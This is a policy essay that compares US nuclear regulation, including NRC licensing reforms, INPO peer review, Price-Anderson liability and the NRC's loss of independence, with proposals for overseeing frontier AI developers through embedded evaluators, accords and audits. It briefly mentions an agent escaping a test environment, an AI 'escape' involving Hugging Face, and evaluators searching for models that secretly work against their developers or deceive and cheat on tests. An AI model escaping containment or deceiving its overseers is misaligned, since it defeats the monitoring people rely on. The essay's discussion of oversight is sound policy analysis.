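Each reactor is a separate construction project with its own site, workforce and loans, and its owner earns nothing until the plant produces electricity. Each day of delay therefore costs the owner money it can't recover. A frontier model is expensive to train but almost free to copy, so a company with approval can serve millions of customers within days.

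The cost of a review is also easier to spread. If somebody had built one plant with 12 of NuScale's certified modules, the $500 million would have come to over $800 per kilowatt of capacity. Ten such plants would have brought it down to about $83. Anthropic has reportedly committed $518 billion to computing over a decade. A $500 million review every four months would cost $15 billion over the same ten years, about 3 percent of that commitment. That would be a real expense, but it would not make a large developer's business uneconomic in the way that doubling the construction time did for some reactors. The same bill could put a small developer out of business.

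An AI company can also use its equipment while it waits. A half-built reactor can't generate electricity, but the chips that trained a model can run experiments or serve customers with an older model. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that had to leave them idle would lose money. A cluster of 32,000 chips bought for $30,000 each and replaced after five years loses about $525,000 in value a day, or about $24 million over 45 days.

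Licensing could hinder AI more than nuclear power in one way. Reactor builders can in principle repeat a design, and a regulator that has approved it once needs to review only what is new about the next site. AI developers want each frontier model to be different from the last, so the regulator would have to review each one as a new design. It would then gain experience fastest by judging developers' methods, which change more slowly than their models.

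The most avoidable mistake in nuclear regulation was changing requirements partway through construction. Cole Salvador's plan would risk repeating it, because the regulator would settle the requirements while the model was in training. A law could limit this risk by letting the regulator add requirements during training only if it had found a new and serious danger.

### Congress changes the NRC's purpose

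Anyone who proposes an "NRC for AI" has to say which version of the NRC they mean, because the agency is rewriting most of its rules. Congress began this process with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2. The act requires the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also cut fees for advanced reactor applicants and led the NRC to adopt a new mission statement in January 2025.

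The act kept the legal standard of adequate protection but required officials applying it to consider that a refusal or delay could also be a failure. Senators from both parties supported the act, including many who favour strong environmental rules, so dissatisfaction with the NRC's pace went well beyond opponents of regulation.

### Executive Order 14300

Trump's order went further. It says that the NRC "tried to insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard for the harm this did to the country, and that hourly fees rewarded slow reviews. It set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months of the first required step, and this period may be paused only when the applicant is at fault. The order also required staff cuts and a complete revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules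 due by 23 November 2026.

The NRC did not finish overhauling its rules in time. In March 2026 it told a public meeting that it was on target, according to *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026). By September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*). White House officials must now clear the NRC's significant rules, which takes them an average of 70 days per rule, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

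The largest piece is the July 2026 package of 17 measures. Several address the causes of delay that the cost studies describe. The NRC would limit its own ability to require design changes after construction begins, and companies could start more of the work unrelated to safety before they had a licence. A company could hold an approved site indefinitely instead of renewing the permit after 20 years, and renewed operating licences could last 40 years instead of 20.

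Other measures would loosen the safety analysis itself. Applicants could propose alternatives to fixed limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and radiation dose, justified by risk estimates. They could plan for smaller emergency zones around lower-risk plants and build in more populated areas after comparing the risks and benefits. Power Magazine quotes Nieh as saying that "the name of the game right now is optionality", meaning that applicants could keep using the old methods.

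As of early December, the package is still a proposal, but the NRC has finalized some other rules. The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, and may slip.

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Schedules for contested hearings | Final; applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026 |
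| Designs that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorised | Final |
| Narrower role for the outside advisory committee | Issued in final form; takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive |
| Very small reactors | Proposed; final version planned for 26 January 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final version planned for 17 February 2027 |
| The July package of 17 measures | Proposed; final version planned for 26 February 2027 |

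The NRC's new hearing rule addresses one of the oldest complaints, that contested hearings often took years. Judges usually waited for the agency's staff to finish their technical review before starting. Under the new rule, a hearing starts as soon as practicable after the judges accept an objection for argument, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC expects most cases to take 11 to 13.5 months, as K&L Gates explains, and the simplest under six. An AI law that gave the public a right to contest each licence would need much faster hearings.

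### Early results

Some reviews have become faster. According to Power Magazine, the NRC renewed 18 operating licences in the year after the order. The magazine also reports that the NRC completed one renewal, for the Robinson plant in South Carolina, in under 12 months, a record for a plant's second renewal. Renewals are easier than approving a new design because inspectors have watched the plants for decades.

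The NRC's current review of a uranium enrichment plant shows how a shortened schedule can slip. The agency agreed to review the plant, which the French-owned company Orano wants to build in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on a shorter schedule partly because the design seemed close to one it had examined before. Its staff then found fewer similarities than they had expected. Orano had answered only about half of the NRC's questions when it asked for more time, and the agency moved the planned completion of its review from April to June 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Pushes Orano Project Ike Review to June 2027* (2026). An AI developer would probably claim that a new model was similar to its predecessor, and the regulator would need time to check.

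Britain is also trying to speed up reactor reviews, although its regulator relies on safety cases and writes fewer detailed rules. UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027* reports that officials want to cut design reviews from three or four years to two. British reviews have taken about as long as NuScale's, which suggests that detailed American rules are not the only reason for long reviews, since judging a complicated and dangerous machine takes time under either system.

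### Objections from the safety side

An NRC rule that lets applicants for commercial reactor licences reuse test results from demonstration reactors overseen by the Energy Department or the military drew nearly 140 comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York were among the sceptics, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents said that some of the military data could be secret, and that the two departments accept different levels of risk and different containment arrangements. The NRC added a passage confirming that its safety standards still apply and that it will do its own review.

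The proposal on radiation protection would remove the duty to keep doses as low as is reasonably achievable, which applies even to doses below the legal limit. That duty rests on the linear no-threshold model, under which any dose of radiation carries a cancer risk proportional to its size. Trump's order says the model lacks a sound scientific basis, but a 2006 review by the US National Academies found that it fitted the evidence best. David Richardson and colleagues (2023), who followed about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, found that cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign that low doses were less harmful per unit. The NRC argues that the duty has produced open-ended demands over tiny doses, and a company could agree and still accept the model.

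Some of the strongest criticism concerns staffing. The NRC has lost staff, and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs in the 2027 budget year. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks". Reviews can become faster because the regulator has stopped asking pointless questions or because it no longer has anyone who knows which questions to ask, and review times alone are not enough to determine which has happened.

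The Nuclear Innovation Alliance supports faster licensing and thinks many of the new rules would make it more efficient, but its *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* says the NRC must add guardrails to preserve adequate protection. The Alliance also wants the agency to publish commissioners' voting records and the drafts that staff send them, and to check that the many new rules will work together.

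Nobody can yet tell whether the changes will produce more reactors or more accidents. A large reactor takes at least five years to build even when the work goes well, and serious accidents are so rare that a slightly less safe industry could run for decades without one. Legislators who want to copy the reformed NRC for AI would be relying on what the reforms are meant to do, because the results will not be known before the 2030s.

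## Industry self-policing after Three Mile Island and in AI

Since December 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants have supplemented the NRC's inspections with their own through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends engineers from one company to inspect another's plants. In September 2026 David Victor, of the University of California San Diego, proposed in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies create an equivalent. Self-policing appeals to people who want more oversight of AI but expect a licensing agency to be slow or badly informed. Critics doubt that competitors will police one another unless a government makes them.

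### Victor's argument

Victor thinks regulation does two jobs. It learns about new dangers and teaches companies how to avoid them, and it imposes binding rules and punishes companies that break them. He attributes INPO's success to doing only the first. In his view, AI executives who ask for regulation mostly want a system for learning and for controlling the pace of development. Other companies, and apparently the Trump administration, are so afraid of burdensome rules that they resist any intervention.

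Victor would start with the big companies working in the United States, because a few of them control most of the market for frontier models, and expand to other countries later. He also wants reviewers who understand the technology, since a review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing". INPO borrows many of its reviewers from its members, but Victor expects AI companies to refuse to lend their best people or expose their secrets, so he would hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well.

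Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, which gives him inside knowledge of the organisation and some reason to think well of it. He told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation depended on a government that was ready to step in. His example was the electricity industry, which began policing the reliability of its own grid after a blackout in the northeastern United States because it expected stricter rules otherwise. But the industry's standards were still voluntary when the 2003 blackout happened, and Congress made them mandatory two years later.

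Many campaigners want to go straight to mandatory rules. On 16 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders for government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They welcomed the companies' recent promises of openness but objected that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Victor also wants outsiders to see inside the companies, but he disagrees with the campaigners about who should decide what happens when the outsiders find a problem.

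### How INPO works

The political scientist Joseph Rees described INPO's first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, many on loan from other companies, to each plant for roughly two weeks. They watch crews run the reactor and deal with simulated emergencies, follow maintenance jobs and interview managers. The NRC mostly checks whether a plant complies with its licence and the regulations, while INPO looks at how well people run the plant, for instance whether an operator who sees an odd reading stops to investigate.

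INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The company receives the grade and a detailed report, and the public sees neither. Secrecy encourages plant workers to speak frankly to the visitors. It also lets INPO criticise a company harshly without giving the company's opponents material for a lawsuit.

At an annual meeting, INPO shows the industry's chief executives how one another's plants have scored. An executive with a poor grade has to face people who know that an accident at his plant could close theirs. Rees thinks this embarrassment in front of peers provided much of the pressure that fines provide in ordinary regulation.

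Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor INPO grades. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that reactor owners control, covers damage to plants. It requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Since the NRC requires every plant to carry property insurance, a company that left INPO could find it hard to keep its licence.

Since 1980, INPO has also collected reports of faults, picked out the serious ones and told every plant what to do about them. Such a system should have alerted the operators at Three Mile Island to incidents like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977.

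In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on INPO's approval of training programmes instead of writing its own training rules. Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that this approval could not replace the binding regulations Congress had ordered the agency to issue. The NRC can read INPO's reports but generally leaves them with the companies. In 1992 the same court allowed the NRC to keep INPO's incident reports secret, largely because companies might stop handing over such material if the agency published it.

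### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's best-known success was at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the company's executives had done little in response. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO and a group of executives from other utilities then examined the company's recovery plan, found it inadequate and blamed the company's leaders. The chief executive and the president left in 1988, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new managers.

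The NRC would have had trouble forcing out a company's leaders, because it regulates the plant and has few rules about who should run the business. INPO could do it because its criticism came from other utilities. But its earlier warnings had failed, and Philadelphia Electric's directors acted only when the NRC had closed the plant and every idle month was costing the company money.

INPO's method failed at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the 1977 valve incident. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed to do so, was holding in the cooling water. The acid had leaked for years and left rust and white deposits that staff could see. INPO's visits during that time did not lead anyone to find the hole, although its reviewers are supposed to notice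 when managers put production ahead of safety.

The NRC missed the hole too. Its staff had drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002. FirstEnergy, the operator's parent company, had given the NRC misleading information, and in 2006 the operator agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. INPO and the NRC were meant to be separate layers of protection, but both relied heavily on what the company told them, so a dishonest or careless company could weaken both at once.

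American plants have improved greatly since INPO began. They produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and have produced about 90 percent for most of this century. Automatic shutdowns have fallen from around seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Rees and Victor give INPO much of the credit. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had good reason to keep expensive plants running, so these figures cannot show how much INPO contributed to the improvement.

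### Price-Anderson and shared liability

Reactor owners also have a legal reason to care about one another's safety. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because insurers would not cover the largest possible accidents and companies would not build reactors without cover. Each site's owner must now buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors in the scheme, these contributions could raise almost $15.8 billion, bringing the total with insurance to roughly $16.3 billion.

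A company with ten reactors could therefore owe $1.66 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. The law also puts all liability on the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a serious release of radiation, victims do not have to prove negligence. In return, the industry owes nothing beyond the total, and Congress would decide whether to provide more compensation. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, far below the limit. Congress renewed the act in 2024 for another 40 years.

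Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would cover what he calls critical AI occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Only the developer of the frontier model involved would be liable, whether or not it had been careless, and the law would cap its liability. Developers would have to buy insurance to cover that liability.

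Trout argues for compulsory insurance partly because a company cannot lose more than it owns, so a damages claim of $500 billion deters a start-up no more than one of $5 billion. He also thinks the developer that most underestimates a danger is the one most likely to release a risky model. An insurer would have its own money at stake and could observe several companies, so it could correct that developer's optimism by charging it more. Judging from nuclear power, he expects insurers to study how accidents happen, monitor their customers, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter regulation. He does not regard insurance as a substitute for regulation.

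One serious objection to a cap is that it removes the financial incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Japan expects to pay about 9 trillion yen, or some $60 billion, in compensation for Fukushima, nearly four times the American total of $16 billion. A company whose liability stops at $16 billion saves no more by preventing a $60 billion disaster than by preventing a $16 billion one. Without a cap, however, insurers may refuse to sell the policies. In a second paper the same year, Trout suggested that the government insure the losses that no private insurer would take and charge developers according to the danger they pose, though officials would then have to price risks that nobody can yet measure.

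The shared payments would also be split among only a few companies. If six developers had to raise the same $15.8 billion, each would owe about $2.6 billion after one company's accident. That is enough to make a chief executive care about a competitor's security. Anthropic or OpenAI could pay it, but few smaller developers could.

### Whether INPO's conditions hold for AI companies

Rees's account suggests that INPO worked because its members suffered for one another's accidents, hardly competed, could share what they knew, and faced a regulator able to shut down their plants. An AI version would need substitutes for any of these conditions that the AI industry lacks.

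Reactor owners learned that one company's accident could affect them all. Within weeks of Three Mile Island, the NRC made other companies shut down reactors from the same manufacturer. AI companies share some consequences too. The FTC's investigation covers several of them, and one outside firm's faulty test scenario led to incidents at more than one customer. But California sued only OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face, and no regulator ordered Anthropic or Google to shut down any systems. Victor doubts that any escape so far is alarming enough to produce a serious system of self-regulation.

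The absence of competition is the hardest condition for AI companies to meet. In 1979 each utility had a monopoly in its own territory, so Philadelphia Electric's neighbours gained no customers from its disgrace. A customer worried about ChatGPT can switch to Claude the same afternoon. An AI company would hesitate to let a competitor's engineers watch its staff at work for two weeks, and if a bad grade leaked, the competitor's sales team would soon hear about it.

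Competition need not reduce safety, however. Many states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s, and companies that sold power at market prices bought some of the reactors. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not get worse after these sales and may have improved slightly. A reactor makes money only while it runs, and a safe plant runs more. But an AI company can make money from a model released too early, at least until something goes wrong.

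Nuclear utilities also have little reason to hide what they know from one another, since a better way to maintain a pump does not help one utility take customers from another. AI companies do hide what they know, and much of it concerns both safety and the speed of development. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's November report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a road map" for going faster. Companies could more easily share accounts of security failures, such as how an agent got out of a test environment, because these reveal less about how to build a better model.

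Antitrust law limits what AI companies can share and agree on. Competitors that agree on when to release products, or how fast to improve them, risk breaking the law, whereas INPO never had to ask its members to produce less electricity. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has also warned companies against citing safety to obtain rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

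Victor writes that AI's biggest problem may be that the government "seems to have lost that ability to intervene credibly". That is a little too strong, since the administration's export controls led Anthropic to disable its two best models in June 2026, and the Democrats' victory in November makes a federal law more likely. But export controls are an improvised tool. INPO could tell a stubborn chief executive what the NRC would probably do next, while nobody can tell an AI executive with any confidence what the government would do.

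AI companies also vary in their willingness to accept oversight. Victor told KPBS that Anthropic and perhaps OpenAI seemed keener on it than Microsoft or Meta. Every American company with a commercial reactor joined INPO, but if even one large AI company stayed out of a similar body, it could win customers from members that had slowed down to be inspected.

### What AI companies have built so far

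The existing arrangements for AI differ mainly in how much access outsiders get. Of the arrangements in the table, only Hassabis's proposal would let an outsider stop a release.

| Arrangement | What outsiders may inspect | What they may publish | Who could stop a model | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Only what members choose to share | Its own guidance | Nobody | An agreement to share information; draft jailbreak ratings |
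| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems that risk staff use | Its findings, with limited redactions | Anthropic only | Six METR employees have access |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Their findings, with redactions | OpenAI only | Short pilots agreed |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Models up to 30 days before release | Not settled | The body, once review becomes compulsory | Proposal |
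| White House accord | Companies' safety controls, through an auditor | Reports go to a board committee | The company's board | Auditors due by 31 December |

Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum is made up of companies in the industry, but it performs few of INPO's functions. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, and in 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum does not conduct site visits or grade companies. The closest equivalent to a peer inspection took place outside the Forum in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models for bad behaviour and published the results. Each company used ordinary API access with some safeguards relaxed, so neither learned how the other trained or secured its models.

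### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman promised to match him. The idea addresses a weakness of earlier testing, in which companies often gave testers a nearly finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers cannot examine if they see only the final model.

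METR's arrangement with Anthropic goes furthest. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

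Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all the evidence about its safety because some would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine that evidence and report their conclusions. It is creating three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the middle level may publish without approval, subject to redactions, while those at the lowest do narrow studies and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing Anthropic's claims about chemical and biological weapons.

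METR's earlier reviews suggest that outsiders can criticise a company that lets them in. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. In November, after studying about 11 weeks of internal data, METR reported that Anthropic's August report understated how much AI development was speeding up. Both reviews mildly embarrassed Anthropic, but neither required it to act. McCandlish says the November study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so nobody has yet seen what the new arrangement will produce.

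METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free access to their models. Anthropic pays its other main partner, the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

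OpenAI announced its version on 16 November with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including bad behaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help with training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to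 a contractor's than an inspector's.

These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they cannot read the company's internal chat system. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen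 the relationships.

The condition about employees is the most damaging because an evaluator who talks mainly to approved staff might never meet people like the OpenAI employees who noticed early signs of the Hugging Face trouble. INPO's visitors may not publish anything either, but they can question a plant's workers. The plant also has resident inspectors from the NRC, whom its owner does not choose.

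AI evaluators also have to inform the public, a job INPO never had. INPO can keep its grades secret because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. No public agency inspects Anthropic or OpenAI in this way, so the public will get almost no independent information beyond what METR and other evaluators are allowed to publish. If an AI body copied INPO's secrecy without an equivalent of the NRC, the public would know less about AI developers than reactor neighbours know about the plants near them. Apollo secured the right to say publicly what it could not examine, which at least shows readers where the gaps are.

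### Hassabis's plan and the White House accord

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American industry standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and most must join it. It examines them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models to the new body up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. The reviews would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the United States. The body would then in effect license models, though industry would fund it and help write its tests.

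Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. In that report, Eastland and Cook cite unnamed people who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an agency that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reporters could not establish which tests the agency would run or who would pay for it, and Trump had not yet reviewed the plan. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's proposal, giving it more industry support than any other.

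Three researchers writing for the Council accept the FINRA model but worry that companies paying their own evaluators would resemble the banks that paid agencies to rate their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Those agencies gave high ratings to securities that later failed. The researchers would let companies pay for shared testing equipment but would fund the writing of standards only with money from outside the industry. They also point out that the tests would produce secrets that foreign spies want, a problem FINRA has never had.

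By the end of September the administration had chosen a lighter approach. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors review the results and make sure managers fix problems. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement and that some commentators think its requirements are vague.

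After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committees meet by the January deadline. None of these deadlines has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have met them.

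A company that breaks the accord might still face legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can gradually define what counts as reasonable behaviour, even for companies that never made them. A judge in a negligence case could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. The FTC can also act against a company that deceives consumers about its safety practices. Voluntary commitments would then work a little like INPO's standards, with judges and the FTC partly filling the NRC's role.

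### Private verifiers under state law

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. The original bill would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in injury lawsuits. Certifiers could have inspected developers' safety plans and withdrawn their certificates, but developers could have kept selling their models without one. Certifiers competing for customers would also have been tempted to require less of developers, as the rating agencies were of the companies they rated.

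AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on matters such as conflicts of interest, but it would not require any developer to hire one. Neither bill became law that year. SB 53 did, but it requires no outside audit. Singer and colleagues, who studied how to implement SB 53, say it relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives officials some power to check their claims. They think California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

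Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require annual audits of large frontier developers whether or not they have joined an industry body or signed an accord. A bad audit will not by itself keep a model off the market, but it could affect insurers, investors and judges, much as a poor INPO grade affects a plant's insurance premiums. No auditor has yet done this work. Good ones may be scarce, because the organisations with the most experience examining frontier models are small and several already work with the companies they would audit.

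## Independence, expertise and political control of the regulator

President Trump has brought much of the NRC's work under White House control since early 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court made it doubtful that Congress could protect an AI regulator from similar control. Yet people who propose an "NRC for AI" usually picture an agency that can turn down a powerful company without asking the White House. INPO also needed such an agency to back it up, as the Peach Bottom case showed.

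### How Congress protected the NRC

When Congress created the NRC, it gave the five commissioners staggered five-year terms so that a new president could not replace them all at once. No more than three may belong to the same political party. The law lets the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. A commissioner who voted against a reactor the president wanted could therefore expect to keep her job.

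The president still chose the chairman and nominated new members, and Congress set the budget. Stein argues in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the agency was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. The protection mattered most when the president disliked a particular decision, because he could not threaten the people making it.

### White House control since 2025

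According to McGuire of the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Trump ordered independent agencies in February 2025 to submit their rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that has reviewed ordinary departments' rules under the same procedure since 1993. NPR (2025) called this a radical departure for the NRC. The office told the NRC to send it every draft rule, and it decides case by case which ones are significant, according to E&E News' *White House weighs NRC overhaul*. It can comment on or edit the significant ones before returning them to the commissioners.

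If the NRC and the White House cannot agree, the president decides. The NRC confirmed this in E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, which also reports that the public sees a draft only after the two have agreed on it. Steve Burns, a former NRC chairman, said the review had made the agency's work less transparent. The review has also caused delay. In February 2026, a rule on fusion power had been waiting at the White House since the previous July.

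Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, in June 2025 without claiming that he had neglected his duties. In January 2026 Trump replaced the chairman. According to SEJ's *How The NRC Lost Its Independence*, this left the commission with three Republicans and two Democrats. Three serving officials told E&E News anonymously that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction (The Jackpot's *How the NRC Lost Its Independence* reprints the passage). Outsiders cannot check how often that happens, but the president officially has the final say over draft rules.

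### Accountability and its limits

The administration's main justification is that independent agencies use the president's power without answering to him. Voters can remove a president but not an NRC commissioner. The White House also considers the NRC too cautious to deliver the reactors the country needs. Ho Nieh, the new chairman, accepts the goal of faster licensing but denies that safety has suffered. He told a conference in June that "independence does not mean isolation" (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

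Critics reply that safety decisions need protection from this kind of pressure. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told CNN that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC". Allison Macfarlane, another former chairman, cited Fukushima, where Japanese regulators let the operator largely police itself (Nilsen 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency*). The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, while the NRC still has its own staff and publishes its safety reviews. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* also objects to Trump's instruction that the NRC consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, because both have reasons to speed up construction of power plants for AI.

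The accountability argument has some force. How much risk the public should accept in exchange for cheaper electricity is partly a political question, and engineers have no special right to answer it. But if the White House persuades the NRC to weaken a draft rule before anyone else sees it, voters won't know to hold the president responsible. An unsafe reactor might also run for 20 years before an accident, and by then the president who hurried its approval would have left office. Harm from an AI model could appear within months, so elections may work slightly better as a check on AI decisions than on nuclear ones.

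### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to limit the president's power to fire FTC commissioners.

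Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises executive power for him. He said FTC commissioners exercise that power because they write binding rules, enforce them through the agency's own hearings, and sue companies in federal court. He added that an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics, because members of Congress gain influence over it instead.

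The ruling applies directly only to the FTC, and Roberts said the Court was not deciding the fate of other officials. But NRC commissioners, like FTC commissioners, write binding rules and enforce them against companies. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to come under the president's control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School was more cautious about the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets. He noted that the justices had not explicitly ended its members' protection from removal.

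On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which the justices traced to the national banks of the early republic. The NRC has no eighteenth-century predecessor, and an AI commission would have an even weaker claim to this exception. Roberts also left open whether judges on special courts such as the Tax Court can keep such protection.

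The NRC would probably keep the rest of its structure, including its five seats, Senate confirmation and its duty to consult the public on rules. When the Court has found a limit on dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that limit and left the rest of the law in force. Sotomayor objects that the other safeguards mean much less without protection from dismissal, because a president can satisfy a rule about party balance and then fire everyone from the other party.

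### What Congress could still do

The Congressional Research Service lists some substitutes that Congress could adopt, such as requiring a minimum number of members to be present before a commission acts, or more than a bare majority to approve a decision. The NRC already needs three members present, so a president who fired everyone except a loyal chairman would leave it unable to vote. But the president could now fire both Democrats and still have the three members needed for a vote.

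Congress could require four votes for decisions by a five-member AI commission, so that at least one member from the minority party would have to agree. Two empty seats would then stop every release if the commission needed four votes to approve a model, or let every model through if it needed four votes to block one. A president who disliked the law could get the result he wanted by leaving seats vacant.

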